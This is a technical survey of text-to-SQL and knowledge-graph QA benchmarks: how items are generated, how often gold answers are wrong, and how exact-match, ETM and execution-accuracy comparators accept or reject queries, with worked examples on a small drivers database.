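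The program created more items by swapping other entities into each query, keeping a swap only if the new query returned something. This turned 4,969 canonical queries into 64,331 questions, about 13 from each. Students had judged each query's plausibility only with its original entities, so the swapped versions are less certain to be plausible. Readers also cannot check some of the answers, such as the gold answer of 20,104 to "How many titles from Netflix have the same genre as The Big Hustle?"

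Gu and colleagues examined 100 of the canonical queries with all their paraphrases. Three canonical questions differed in meaning from their queries, mostly because the annotator had read a relation in the wrong direction, and 12 of 576 paraphrases differed from the canonical question. They put the overall error rate at 5.6%, well below the 17% in *Overnight*, most likely because of the layers of checking. This rate measures whether a question matches its query, and they did not check whether the answers were true.

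### Constraints as an answer key: ERBench

*ERBench* (Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses schema-driven generation to test what a language model learned in training. The model has no access to the database, which serves only as the answer key. The researchers took about 1,500 records from each of five public databases, on films, footballers, airports, songs and books, and stated functional dependencies for each database.

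For films, one dependency is that the release year, a star and the director determine the title. The program can use it to generate the question "Is there a 2009 film in which James Cameron directed CCH Pounder?" The correct answer is yes, and the model must also explain its answer. The program searches the explanation for the title, *Avatar*, because a model can guess "yes" but is unlikely to name the right film by luck.

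Foreign keys allow questions that take more steps to answer. One question asks whether the city of Lionel Messi's 2019 club has hosted the Summer Olympics. The program can follow the keys from player to club, from club to city, and from city to Olympic years, and check the explanation at every step.

The results show why a yes-or-no key is not enough. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the figures count only questions about entities that each model said it knew:

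| Model and questions | Correct when the answer is yes | Correct when the same question is negated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, films | 85% | 6% |
| GPT-4, films | 65% | 51% |
| Llama 2, films | 5% | 100% |

Llama 2 answered "no" to almost everything, so it scored perfectly on negated questions whether or not it knew the films. Searching the explanations exposed a different kind of guessing by GPT-4, which answered 68% of the plain airport questions correctly but gave both the right answer and the right airport in only 20% of its replies.

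To test how well a keyword search judges an explanation, Oh and colleagues read 500 responses from each of six models. The search was right about 95.5% of the time on average. Most mistakes occurred when an explanation contained the keyword but contradicted itself.

*ERBench*'s dependencies are claims about the world, so they are more doubtful than id → team in the drivers database, which follows from a key. *ERBench* leaves it to a database's owner to decide whether its dependencies hold. An actor can make two films with the same director in one year, and the program would then reject an explanation that named the other film. Some of the footballer questions assume that a player's name determines his club, which is the same problem as the two Anas. Checking that each name is unique in the table would not fully solve it, because the model's training data may include another player with that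 name who is not in the table.

### Invented worlds and invented databases

Test designers can ensure that an answer key is complete by inventing every fact in it. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates a fictional population for each test. It creates family trees, adds friendships at random, and gives each person a date of birth, a job and a hobby. Templates turn these facts into short articles, and the language model receives only the articles.

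A grammar then generates questions and Prolog queries in parallel, much as the *Overnight* grammar did. It can nest relations to any depth, as in "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?" The query returns every correct answer, and there may be several because a person can have more than one friend. The model has to list them all and is scored on how much its list overlaps with the gold list. Gong and colleagues gave every character a unique name in their experiments, though the software also allows repeated names.

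Each world comes with 500 questions, ten from each of 50 templates. A different random seed produces a different world, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. Generating a world of 100 people took about a second, one of 100,000 took under six minutes on eight processor cores, and one of a million took just under four hours. The researchers also tried having a language model write the articles, but found factual errors in them and kept to templates.

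The facts in such a world are complete and cannot be outdated. However, the questions cover only relatives, friends, dates of birth, jobs and hobbies, and the articles contain sentences like "The job of David is a farmer." A high score shows that a model can find and combine facts in very regular text, a narrower skill than reading an encyclopedia.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSQL*, invented databases instead, in order to train text-to-SQL models. Their dataset, SynSQL-2.5M, has 2,544,390 items over 16,583 databases. (It is a separate project from *SynSQL*, which adds data to existing benchmarks.) Language models carried out every step:

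1. Given a table from the web, a model imagined a business that might use it and designed a database for that business, with ten tables on average.
2. The first designs were too simple, with about four columns per table and some keys missing, so a model added columns and completed the keys.
3. A model wrote SQL queries at one of four levels of complexity.
4. A model turned each query into a question in one of nine styles, including formal, vague and metaphorical.
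5. A model wrote out the reasoning that leads from the question to the query.

The team produced each query before its question, arguing that it is easier to describe a query accurately than to write a correct one. That is plausible for short queries, but Spider 2.0's specialists also started from the query and still made many errors on long ones.

Models trained on SynSQL-2.5M matched or beat much larger ones, including GPT-4o, on average over nine text-to-SQL datasets, so the items are useful as training examples. They would make a weaker test because each table comes with only two example rows, which would often be too few to distinguish a right query from a wrong one.

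Other generators aim for realistic schemas. Zhu and Choi describe SQaLe, which generates queries for 135,875 real-world schemas, some with thousands of tables and obscure column names. They argue that synthetic questions still have a clear and consistent logic that real users' questions lack, and they conclude from their own training experiments that carefully correcting a small dataset matters more than scale.

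### What the generators share with WikiSQL and Spider

Like WikiSQL and Spider, these generators mostly get their gold answers by running a query, so a program can grade replies without human judgment. New items take much less work than Spider's, which students wrote by hand. Keeping the query also lets the makers update the answers when the data change. *CBench* (2021) did this for existing graph benchmarks by running their stored queries on newer versions of the graphs. It notes that the same update would take a great deal of manual work for benchmarks that had stored only answers.

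The wording of the questions depends on how much people contribute. Templates produce stilted questions, and paraphrasing makes them more fluent but can change their meaning. The range of questions depends on the grammar, which can guarantee that every query type it includes appears, but can't add types that its designers left out. The students who wrote Spider's questions, by contrast, could depart from such patterns.

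The larger difference is in what makes an answer correct. A Spider question is about its own database. If `drivers` lists Ana under Red, then Red is the correct answer even if she moved to Blue last week. A question drawn from Freebase or about the films in *ERBench* reads as a question about the world, so a true answer can be marked wrong if the source is out of date or incomplete.

### Computed answers that are false of the world

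Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked how often this happens. They sampled over 1,000 items from 16 sets of questions about knowledge graphs. Two annotators reviewed each item independently, looking at whether the answer was true, whether the question was clear, and whether any stored query was faithful to it. They then settled their disagreements by discussion. On average, only 57% of the items in a set were correct. The table gives six of the sets:

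| Question set | How its makers obtained the questions | Items checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBaseQA | collected trivia questions, matched to Freebase | 60 | 98.7% |
| WebQSP | questions from Google's search suggestions | 100 | 52.0% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | a program extended WebQSP's queries, and workers reworded them | 300 | 49.3% |
| Dynamic-KGQA | a language model wrote them from sampled parts of a graph | 60 | 45.0% |
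| GrailQA | generated queries, with students and crowd workers | 60 | 30.0% |
| MetaQA | one- to three-step questions about a graph of films | 60 | 20.0% |

These figures are rough. GrailQA's 30% is based on 60 items, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points. The paper's numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The rates it lists average about 56%, and it gives MetaQA's rate as 20% in one place and 25% in another. Even so, the faults are far too common for sampling error to explain.

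GrailQA's 30% and the 5.6% error rate that Gu and colleagues reported come from checks that used different criteria. Zhang and colleagues count the question "What fossil specimen dates from the Eocene?" as faulty because the gold answer is *Darwinius masillae*, and many other fossils date from that period. Gu and colleagues would count it as sound, since the question may match its query perfectly. If Freebase records only one Eocene fossil, the query returns only that one, and a model that names another is marked wrong.

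Which verdict matters depends on the information available to the system. For a system that only queries Freebase, the gold answer is the right target. But the systems that Zhang and colleagues had in mind combine a graph with a language model's own knowledge, so the same item can penalise them for using knowledge that the graph lacks.

Other faults involve outdated answers and ambiguous or misidentified names. One WebQSP question is who is president of Peru "now", and the listed answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Another is what George Wilson does for a living, which could refer to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, a comic-strip neighbour or several athletes. A question in another set compares the elevation of Bristol with that of Jerusalem and includes an identifier to specify which Jerusalem, but the identifier belongs to a musician.

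Using a language model as the generator does not remove these problems. One question in Dynamic-KGQA is "Which American university alumnus shares the same nationality as the creator of Kryptos?", and any American graduate would be a correct answer. Starting from people's questions does not remove the problems either, as WebQSP shows. FreeBaseQA avoids most errors, but GPT-4o answered 90% of its questions without looking at the graph, so the set is too easy to reveal much about systems that search a graph.

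Zhang and colleagues then built their own generator, KGQAGen, on Wikidata, a graph that volunteers keep up to date. It starts from a topic on Wikipedia's list of vital articles and samples a few facts about it. GPT-4.1 judges whether these facts support a question of at least two steps and, if not, selects where to look for more. Once there are enough facts, it writes the question, the answers, the supporting facts and a query. KGQAGen runs the query on Wikidata and keeps the item if the result equals the model's answers. Of 15,451 items, 10,787 passed, and a manual check of a sample of 300 found 289 correct (96.3%).

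This is far better than the older sets, though the team was checking its own work. When the filter finds that the two sets of answers disagree, a smaller model revises the query up to three times, and the program keeps the item if the new result matches. This step never changes the answers, so if GPT-4.1 missed one because the sampled facts did not include it, a revised query could hide the omission.

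Grading the answers also required a judge again, because the systems answer in words and a strict text comparison rejects "Australian dollar" when the gold answer is "AUD". Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini decide whether each rejected answer meant the same as the gold one, which raised GPT-4.1's measured accuracy from 47% to 57%.

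## Comparing the text of queries

Two queries can differ in text and still mean the same thing, just as "AUD" and "Australian dollar" do. But SQL has a fixed grammar, so a comparator can split a query into parts and ignore some differences. Methods called "exact match" vary in how much they ignore.

### From string match to exact set match

String match, the strictest method, compares the two queries as text, usually after standardising details such as spacing and capital letters. If a gold query ends in `WHERE race = 'Monaco' AND points > 10`, string match rejects a query with the same two conditions in the opposite order, even though the order doesn't affect the result.

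Logical-form match, which WikiSQL uses, can accept that query. WikiSQL's marking script, *evaluate.py*, turns each query into a record of its parts and compares the records, by default ignoring the order of the conditions. This method works almost perfectly for WikiSQL because its template allows so little variation. Zhong and colleagues examined about 200,000 queries from eight systems and found only one kind of correct query that such a comparison rejects, a count of a different column in the same table.

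Spider's queries can join tables, nest and group, so there are many more ways to write each one. Yu and colleagues therefore introduced exact set match, which splits a query into clauses and treats each clause as a set. If Cₖ(s) is the set of parts in clause k of query s, a system's query ŝ matches the gold query s when

Cₖ(ŝ) = Cₖ(s) for every clause k.

`SELECT name, team` then matches `SELECT team, name`, and conditions can come in any order.

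### Spider's algorithm on the drivers database

The gold query for "How many drivers scored more than 10 points?" is `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT driver_id) FROM results WHERE points > 10`. Candidate (a), which is also correct, is

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM drivers
WHERE id IN (SELECT driver_id FROM results WHERE points > 10)
```

The steps below follow *spider_evaluation.py*, a copy of Spider's marking script that another project adapted:

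1. Parse both queries into clauses. If the system's query does not parse, put an empty query in its place.
2. Erase the literal values, such as 10, and the word `DISTINCT`.
3. Give columns that a foreign key links a common name, so that `driver_id` counts as `id`.
4. Compute ten partial marks, each 1 or 0. All ten must be 1.
5. Check that the two queries use the same tables.

For these two queries, the comparison comes out as follows:

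| Part | Gold query | Candidate (a) | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT` | `COUNT(id)` | `COUNT(*)` | no |
| `WHERE` | `points >` any value | `id IN` an inner query | no |
| Keywords | `WHERE` | `WHERE`, `IN` | no |
| Grouping, sorting, `AND`/`OR`, set operations | none | none | yes |
| Tables | `results` | `drivers` | no |

Five of the ten partial marks are 0, because the script marks `SELECT` and `WHERE` in two ways each. The other five are 1 only because neither query has the parts those marks cover. A single 0 would have been enough to reject (a).

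The script compares each clause only with the clause of the same name. Both queries contain the condition `points > 10`, but (a) has it in an inner query. Their equivalence depends on a fact about the schema, that each `driver_id` belongs to exactly one driver. The script uses foreign keys to rename columns but has no rule for using this fact to show that the queries are equivalent.

### Wrong queries that match

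The same script accepts this query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(driver_id) FROM results WHERE points > 20
```

This query has the wrong threshold and counts scores instead of drivers. On the benchmark's own Monaco data, it returns 1, while the gold query returns 3. But step 2 erases both differences, so every clause matches and the script accepts the query, even though it rejects another that is always right.

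Yu and colleagues left values out of the comparison on purpose. The best system they tried in 2018 matched only 12.4% of the gold queries on databases it had not seen, and they thought systems should get the structure and columns right first. They also argued that most people know which value they want and lack only the SQL, so they could enter it through an interface. That is a fair reason for measuring structure separately, but a query that matches only in structure can still return the wrong answer.

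Other simplifications are harder to defend. The script never compares the conditions that link tables in a join, an omission that Zhong and colleagues describe as accidental. A query that joins the two tables on `results.points = drivers.id` gets the same mark as one that joins them correctly. For `LIMIT`, which caps the number of rows, the script checks only whether both queries have one, so a query for the top driver matches a query for the top two.

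The script also compares the words `AND` and `OR` as a set, separately from the conditions they connect. `A AND B OR C` therefore matches `A OR B AND C`. SQL applies `AND` before `OR`, so if only A is true, the first expression is false and the second is true.

### How often exact set match was wrong in 2020

Zhong and colleagues measured these errors on 21 systems submitted to Spider. They used a test suite to decide which queries were equivalent to the gold query, and checked 100 of the cases where it accepted a query that exact set match had rejected. The test suite was right in all 100. To make the comparison fair, they fixed the fault with joins and filled the gold values into each system's query before running it.

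Even after the fix, exact set match rejected correct queries on 2.6% of questions on average, and on 8.1% for the worst-affected system. On questions that Spider classes as hard, the average was 4.4% and the worst case was 12.1%. False positives averaged only 0.5%.

The 2.6% error matters mainly because it did not lower every score equally. One system answered 61% of the questions correctly, but exact set match scored it about 8 percentage points too low, which placed it below five less accurate systems.

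The unrepaired script ranked systems much less reliably. Zhong and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 100% when two measures put the systems in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The τ between the official script and the test suite was 40%, so the two ordered roughly 70% of the pairs of systems the same way. After the researchers made the script check join conditions, τ rose to 91%. Most of the disagreement in ranking therefore came from a programming fault, which is much easier to correct than the false negatives. Yu and colleagues made test suite accuracy Spider's official measure in November 2020.

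### Repairing the comparison with trees and rules

*ESM+* (Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi, 2024) revises the text comparison to remove both kinds of error. The revised version checks join conditions, `LIMIT` values and `DISTINCT` throughout the query, and has 20 rules for treating differently written queries as equal. A later version of the paper replaces it with Enhanced Tree Matching (ETM), which has 26 such rules. ETM parses each query into a syntax tree, which shows how the query's parts nest, and rewrites the tree in a standard form. Two queries match if their standard trees have the same structure.

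Many of the rules apply only if the schema guarantees something:

| One form | Other form | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| `COUNT(*)` | `COUNT(c)` | column c is never empty |
| `SELECT DISTINCT c` | `SELECT c` | values of c are unique |
| `c NOT IN (…)` | `EXCEPT (…)` | c is unique and never empty |
| `c BETWEEN x AND y` | `c >= x AND c <= y` | none |

The comparator uses the schema instead of data to decide whether two queries match. On the drivers database, `SELECT DISTINCT id FROM drivers` would match `SELECT id FROM drivers` because `id` is the primary key. The same queries with `name` in place of `id` would not match, because the schema allows two drivers to share a name.

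The rules cover only the equivalences that somebody has thought of. None of the original 20 turns candidate (a) into the gold query, so *ESM+* would still reject it. One rule equates `MAX(c)` with sorting by c and taking the top row, provided the table is not empty, which the keys and column types cannot guarantee. On an empty table, `MAX` returns one row containing `NULL`, while the sort returns no rows.

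Even so, the measured improvement is large. Ascoli and colleagues tested seven systems on Spider's evaluation set, where ETM produced no false negatives and its false positives were at most 0.1% of all items. On BIRD's development items, it wrongly rejected between 0.8% and 2.7%, depending on the system. The researchers wrote the rules after studying real mismatches and then judged their own method, so a model that writes queries differently may well expose gaps in them. A query also counts as correct in these figures only if the declared schema guarantees that it is equivalent to the gold query, so a query that relies on names being unique is an error even if they always are in practice.

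Exact set match was much less accurate on BIRD, where it gave the five systems tested scores between 5.7% and 9.1%. ETM gave them between 22.6% and 36.2%. By the researchers' figures, exact set match rejected about four fifths of each system's correct queries. Its scores therefore mostly reflect the limits of Spider's parser, which cannot handle many of BIRD's longer queries. The script marks a query wrong if the parser fails.

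*Text-to-SQL in the Wild* (2021), which introduced a dataset of Stack Exchange queries, had already used a more capable parser. Its measure gives partial credit based on how many parts of the predicted and reference queries' syntax trees match. This can show that a weak system is improving, but a query with one wrong join condition can score highly and still return a useless answer.

### Why language models lost more marks

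When several equivalent queries were possible, Yu and colleagues had Spider's annotators all choose the same pattern, because inconsistent examples make training harder. Parsers trained on Spider learned these patterns along with the task. Zhong and colleagues studied such parsers in 2020, which helps to explain the fairly low rate of false negatives they found.

A general language model learned SQL from many other sources and writes it in its own style. For example, Ascoli and colleagues found that GPT models tend to write `COUNT(c)` where Spider has `COUNT(*)`. The table gives their results on Spider's evaluation set. The last column is the percentage of all items on which exact set match rejected a correct query.

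| System | Use of Spider's training examples | Exact set match | ETM | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | not used directly | 43.9% | 58.5% | 17.5% |
| DIN-SQL | not used directly | 60.7% | 64.8% | 9.8% |
| SuperSQL | similar examples in the prompt | 65.5% | 70.4% | 8.2% |
| DAIL-SQL | similar examples in the prompt | 66.1% | 68.1% | 3.2% |
| RASAT + PICARD | trained on them | 69.3% | 69.6% | 4.3% |
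| RESDSQL + NatSQL | trained on them | 70.9% | 70.4% | 3.8% |
| CodeS | trained on them | 73.7% | 73.2% | 4.0% |

The first four systems prompt a general language model, and the last three are models fine-tuned on Spider. DAIL-SQL lost no more than the fine-tuned models, so the problem is unfamiliarity with Spider's style rather than language models themselves. SuperSQL also used similar examples and still lost 8.2%, which suggests that a model can't always pick up the style from a few examples.

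The gap was widest for a model with a simple prompt. In the first version of the paper, Claude 3 Opus trailed CodeS by 4.1 percentage points on Spider's development set when the researchers compared query results, but by 46 points on exact set match (33.4% to 79.4%). *ESM+* reduced that difference to 13.8 points.

Systems trained on the benchmark also benefited from the script's omissions. On the development set, they scored 3 to 7 points lower on ETM than on exact set match. Ascoli and colleagues think this is probably because the models did not need to learn what the script never checked, such as the conditions in a join.

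The scoring method may also have affected which systems people submitted. CoSQL, a conversational counterpart of Spider, ranked systems by exact set match, and no system that prompted a general language model appeared on its leaderboard. Such systems topped Spider's own leaderboard, which compared query results.

### What text comparison is still good for

An evaluator can compare the text of queries without running them or having the data. This mattered in 2018, when the systems that Yu and colleagues tested did not predict values, so their queries could not run. It still helps when an evaluator has the schema but cannot access the database. However, the evaluator needs a gold query, and nobody has written one for most of the questions that users ask a working system.

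Text comparison also rejects wrong queries that return the right result by coincidence. `SELECT 3` fails, as do candidates (b) and (c), even when Monaco is the only race. Spider's script lost much of this advantage by ignoring values and joins, but ETM recovers it. Evaluators who care most about rejecting wrong queries therefore have a good reason to use ETM alongside a comparison of results.

Clause-level marks can also show where systems fail. Yu and colleagues scored each type of clause separately on unseen databases. One system, SQLNet, scored 64.0 out of 100 for choosing the right keywords, 44.5 for `SELECT` and 19.8 for `WHERE`. A researcher could see from this that the `WHERE` conditions needed the most work, which a single overall score would not reveal. But the diagnosis is reliable only if the system organises its query as the gold query does. Candidate (a) would be marked down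 for `SELECT` and `WHERE`, though it has no faults in either.

Zhong and colleagues add that people may care how a query works as well as what it returns. One of the most common false negatives in their study was a query that joined a table it did not need, which returns the correct result but takes longer to run. Exact set match penalises the unnecessary join, but it penalises a harmless change such as `COUNT(c)` just as heavily, so running time would be a better measure of speed.

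By 2026, exact match had become a supporting measure. *DB-GPT-Hub* (2024), a toolkit for benchmarking language models, reports exact set match without values alongside execution accuracy. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues describe IBM software with more than twelve measures in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (2026). They consider string match too restrictive, but their software does check whether two queries have equivalent syntax. Dave and colleagues still list exact match among the standard measures, and *ROSE* (2026), which proposes a new measure, formally defines both exact match and ETM.

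Clause-by-clause comparison is also possible without a gold query. In *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (Arif and Singh, 2026), a language model lists the outputs, calculations, filters and groupings that a question requires, and makes the same kind of list for the query. The method then compares the two lists and reports, for instance, that the query applies only some of the required filters. It can monitor a system in daily use without access to the database, but its results depend on how well the language model interprets both the question and the SQL.

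## Comparing the results of queries

An evaluator who has the database can run a query and ignore how it is written. Execution accuracy is the share of items i for which the system's query ŝᵢ and the gold query sᵢ return the same result on database Dᵢ, that is, R(ŝᵢ, Dᵢ) = R(sᵢ, Dᵢ). Benchmarks differ in what they count as the same result.

### What counts as the same result

On the Monaco data, this query finds the teams of the drivers who scored more than 10 points:

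```sql
SELECT drivers.team
FROM results JOIN drivers ON results.driver_id = drivers.id
WHERE results.points > 10
```

It returns Red, Red and Blue, one row each for Ana, Bo and Cy. With `SELECT DISTINCT` it returns only Red and Blue. Whether those two outputs match depends on what the comparator takes them to be:

- Two outputs are equal as sets if every row in one also occurs in the other.
- They are equal as bags, or multisets, if each row also occurs the same number of times in both.
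- They are equal as lists if they have the same rows in the same order.

If the gold output is Red, Red, Blue, three possible replies fare as follows:

| System's output | As sets | As bags | As lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, Red, Blue | match | match | match |
| Blue, Red, Red | match | match | no match |
| Red, Blue | match | no match | no match |

Outputs that are equal as lists are also equal as bags, and outputs that are equal as bags are also equal as sets. Comparing sets therefore never gives a lower score than comparing bags or lists for the same queries.

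Whether duplicate rows should count depends on the question. The answer to "Which teams have a driver with more than 10 points?" should list each team once, so the second Red is unnecessary. The answer to "Give the team of each driver with more than 10 points" should have three rows, one for each driver, so a result of Red, Blue is missing a row.

Columns raise similar problems. A system may return the drivers' names next to their teams, which a strict comparator rejects and a lenient one accepts as long as the gold column is there. *Both Ends Count!* accepts such a table but multiplies its credit by the column precision,

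P = |S ∩ Ŝ| / |Ŝ|,

where S is the set of gold columns and Ŝ the set of returned ones. Names and teams together would earn half the credit for teams alone. Comparators can also ignore the order of the columns, which is usually harmless. But if a question asks who finished directly ahead of whom, swapping the two columns reverses every answer.

Numbers have to be compared with a tolerance, because database engines can differ in the last digits of a calculation. *Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap* (Royer, Oester and colleagues, 2026) allows a difference of 10⁻⁹. This is large enough to cover differences between engines, but it rejects 19.33 as the average of 25, 18 and 15 (19.333…), which most readers would accept.

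Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025), in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, point out that each such allowance can add false positives, while leaving it out can add false negatives. Spider's gold queries show why the choice is hard. For a question about the name and location of the oldest painting, the gold query also returns the year. For a question about which state has the most students, it returns the state without the number. A system that always included the relevant figure, or always omitted it, would fail to match one of these queries.

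### The rules in Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0

*ModularSQL* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) shows from the code of BIRD's marking script that it compares results as sets of rows, so it ignores row order and duplicates. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) notes that column order does count. A system that returns surname and then first name therefore fails if the gold query returns them in the opposite order.

Ignoring duplicates can hide a serious mistake:

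```sql
SELECT drivers.team FROM drivers, results WHERE results.points > 10
```

This query never links the two tables, so the engine pairs each of the four drivers with each of the three high scores. The result has 12 rows, six Red and six Blue. BIRD's rule accepts it because the set of distinct values is still Red and Blue. On large tables the same mistake can produce so many rows that the query never finishes.

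Zhou and Lin rescored published outputs on 1,532 of BIRD's development items to measure how much scores depend on the treatment of duplicate rows. Counting duplicates lowered the scores of one text-to-SQL system, DeepEye-SQL, by 5.81 to 6.79 percentage points across three language models, with one score falling from 72.85% to 66.51%. Two older systems lost 5.22 and 3.39 points.

The gap of about six points probably reflects the habits of the people who wrote the gold queries as well as real errors. Renggli and colleagues found 151 queries in Spider's test set that use `DISTINCT` in the output, but only a very small fraction of the questions asked for unique results. If BIRD's annotators were equally casual about `DISTINCT`, a bag comparison would sometimes penalise a system for failing to guess an arbitrary choice.

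Spider's current script compares bags, or lists if the gold query contains `ORDER BY`, and ignores column order. It would reject the 12-row result above. But by default it deletes `DISTINCT` from both queries before running them. A query that uses `DISTINCT` to return Red, Blue would therefore pass against a gold query that returns Red, Red, Blue, because both return three rows once `DISTINCT` is removed.

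For the SQL versions of Spider 2.0, Lei and colleagues recommend that systems submit a table in a CSV file rather than a query. The marking script checks that the table contains the required gold columns and ignores extra columns. The benchmark can also store more than one acceptable answer per task. In *Spider2 Under the Microscope*, the company Emergence AI counts 1,544 gold tables for the 547 tasks on Snowflake, an average of nearly three per task.

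A correct query no longer produces the stored table if the live data change. A system can also pass by submitting the stored answer without computing it. Emergence AI's modified version drops 23 tasks because of changed data or missing databases, and its script rejects hard-coded answers. Lei and colleagues have repaired their evaluation scripts and rescored the affected systems. They warn that scores may change again as they keep checking the metrics, although the questions stay fixed.

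Even specialists have misdescribed these rules. Renggli and colleagues write that BIRD ignores column order, but its code does not. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025), which describes a system on BIRD's leaderboard, states that any difference in row order scores zero, but the code can accept rows in a different order.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues built IBM's toolkit partly because, they report, implementations of execution accuracy differ in which columns they require, whether row order matters and how they treat empty results. Researchers mostly rely on scripts that come with a single benchmark and compute a single measure. The toolkit reports several versions of execution accuracy: one that requires the exact result, one that gives no credit for empty results, and one that also tolerates differences in the columns. It also accepts several gold queries per question, since a request for "a list of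 customers" could reasonably be answered with ids, names or both.

Allowing extra columns can noticeably change the score. In an earlier update to IBM's evaluation code, *Text2sql execution accuracy metric updates*, the developer oktie (2025) posted a test run on 100 items. The same outputs scored 43% when the columns had to match and 48% when extra columns were allowed. This five-point difference is larger than the gap between many neighbouring entries on a leaderboard.

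### Questions that need a rule of their own

Any fixed rule for comparing results fails on some questions. While correcting BIRD's training data, Zhu and Choi found two kinds of questions on which the benchmark's set comparison fails.

One kind of question asks for any few items from a larger group, such as the titles of "any two papers" by a certain author. An example on the Monaco data is "Name any two drivers who scored more than 10 points." A gold query that ends in `LIMIT 2` might return Ana and Bo. Bo and Cy would be equally correct, but the comparator rejects that answer because the sets differ. Zhu and Choi remove the limit from the gold query, so it returns Ana, Bo and Cy. They then check that the system's result is a subset of those rows and has the requested number of rows.

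The other kind of question asks for a ranking, such as the top five products in descending order of quantity sold. A set has no order, so a set comparison accepts the right five products in any sequence, even from worst to best. For these questions, Zhu and Choi compare lists, and every cell must match the cell in the same position of the gold table.

Royer and colleagues choose the rule for each question automatically. Their comparator, DF-Match, uses a language model to decide whether the question asks for a ranking and whether it fixes the number of rows. By this labelling, 13.4% of BIRD's questions involve a ranking. For those, DF-Match runs extra queries to find tied rows. Suppose Bo had tied Ana with 25 points in Monaco, and the question is who scored the most. A gold query ending in `ORDER BY points DESC LIMIT 1` would return Ana or Bo, whichever the engine put first. DF-Match looks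 up everyone with 25 points and accepts either name.

Zhu and Choi instead rewrite the gold query to return everyone who is tied, so a system that named only Bo would fail. Both policies are defensible. Renggli and colleagues count 335 items, about 15% of Spider's test set, whose gold queries end in `ORDER BY` and `LIMIT`, and they found that very few of the questions they sampled specify how to handle ties.

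The evidence for DF-Match is encouraging but limited. One person examined 103 cases in which it disagreed with BIRD's rule and sided with DF-Match in 96.1% of them. This is a good reason to prefer DF-Match when the two disagree, but it doesn't show how often they agree and are both wrong. In another test, the researchers converted gold queries into a different format and back. DF-Match classified about 95% to 97% of the reconstructed BIRD queries as equivalent to the originals, 14 to 16 percentage points more than BIRD's rule did. If these additional matches are correct, BIRD's rule rejects many harmless variations.

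Royer and colleagues also argue that DF-Match never produces a false positive when it classifies the question correctly, which would make its score a lower bound on a system's true accuracy. This can hold for whether the two outputs match, but a wrong query can still return the right output.

### Right results from wrong queries

Two different queries return the same result whenever the data lack a case that would distinguish them. The table lists five common gaps in the data. `NULL` is SQL's marker for a missing value.

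| Missing from the data | Queries that then agree | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated values | `COUNT(driver_id)` and `COUNT(DISTINCT driver_id)` | a second result for Ana |
| Boundary values | `points > 10` and `points >= 10` | a score of exactly 10 |
| `NULL` | `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(points)` | a driver with no recorded score |
| Ties | `ORDER BY points DESC LIMIT 1` and `points = (SELECT MAX(points) FROM results)` | two drivers on 25 points |
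| Any row that qualifies | any two queries that return nothing | one row that meets the gold query's conditions |

The gaps are easy to overlook because they seem like ordinary features of the data. In an example from Zhu and Choi, the gold query calculates the average value of a customer's orders, while the system's query averages the prices of individual items. Both return the same result because this customer never bought more than one item at a time. *FLEX* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a query for the student with the highest score that needlessly restricts the search to students under 19. It returns the right student because the database has nobody older than 18.

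Missing values need particular care because SQL functions differ in how they treat them. If a fifth driver enters the Monaco race and the table records `NULL` for the score, `COUNT(*)` gives 5 and `COUNT(points)` gives 4. The right count depends on whether the question is about drivers who entered or drivers with a score. If the table has no such driver, both queries return the same count, so comparing results cannot show whether the system used the right one.

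A wrong query can match the gold result most easily when that result is empty. Any query that returns no rows will match, whether it happens to filter them all out or is always empty, like `SELECT 1 WHERE False`. In another of oktie's test runs, all ten gold results were empty, and the system's score fell from 20% to 0% when empty matches got no credit. BIRD avoids this problem by requiring every gold query to return something. A benchmark that keeps empty gold results, perhaps because "nobody" is sometimes the true answer, needs another way to check those items.

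Large databases should help, since they are more likely to contain cases where different queries return different results. *CodeS* (2024), which describes a family of text-to-SQL models, gives this as the reason why BIRD can rely on execution accuracy. But even a large database may lack such cases. With a million orders in the table, the two averages above still differ only if the customer in question has an order with more than one item. Many questions also have a single number or name as their answer, which a wrong query can match by accident more easily than a long table. *SpotIt*, which searches for a database on which two queries return different results, found that tests on BIRD's own data often miss real differences between queries.

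### How often experts disagree with the comparator

Kim and colleagues drew 200 queries at random from the output of two systems on BIRD. The comparator had marked half of the queries as matching the gold result and half as not matching. Three SQL experts, each with more than three years of experience, independently judged whether each query answered its question, then settled their disagreements.

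| | Experts: right | Experts: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Result matched | 79 | 21 |
| Result did not match | 17 | 83 |

Execution match agreed with the experts on 162 of the 200 queries, or 81%. Because half of the sample matched, a comparator that ignored the queries would agree with the experts about half the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.81 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.62, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

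About a fifth of the matched queries were wrong, despite BIRD's large databases. The two kinds of error partly cancel in a total score. If the rates in the table held for all of a system's queries, a system with an execution accuracy of 57% would have answered about 52% of the questions correctly. Below about 45%, execution accuracy would instead understate the system's true accuracy. These estimates are uncertain by several percentage points because each half had 100 queries.

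Kim and colleagues then built a judge, FLEX, that gives a language model the question, the schema, the external knowledge and both queries. The instructions depend on whether the results matched. If they did, the model checks for faults that might not show up with the data used, such as an unnecessary condition or careless treatment of `NULL`. If they did not, it checks whether the difference is acceptable or the gold query is wrong. The model is shown the two results only if they differ, because seeing identical results made it too likely to approve a query.

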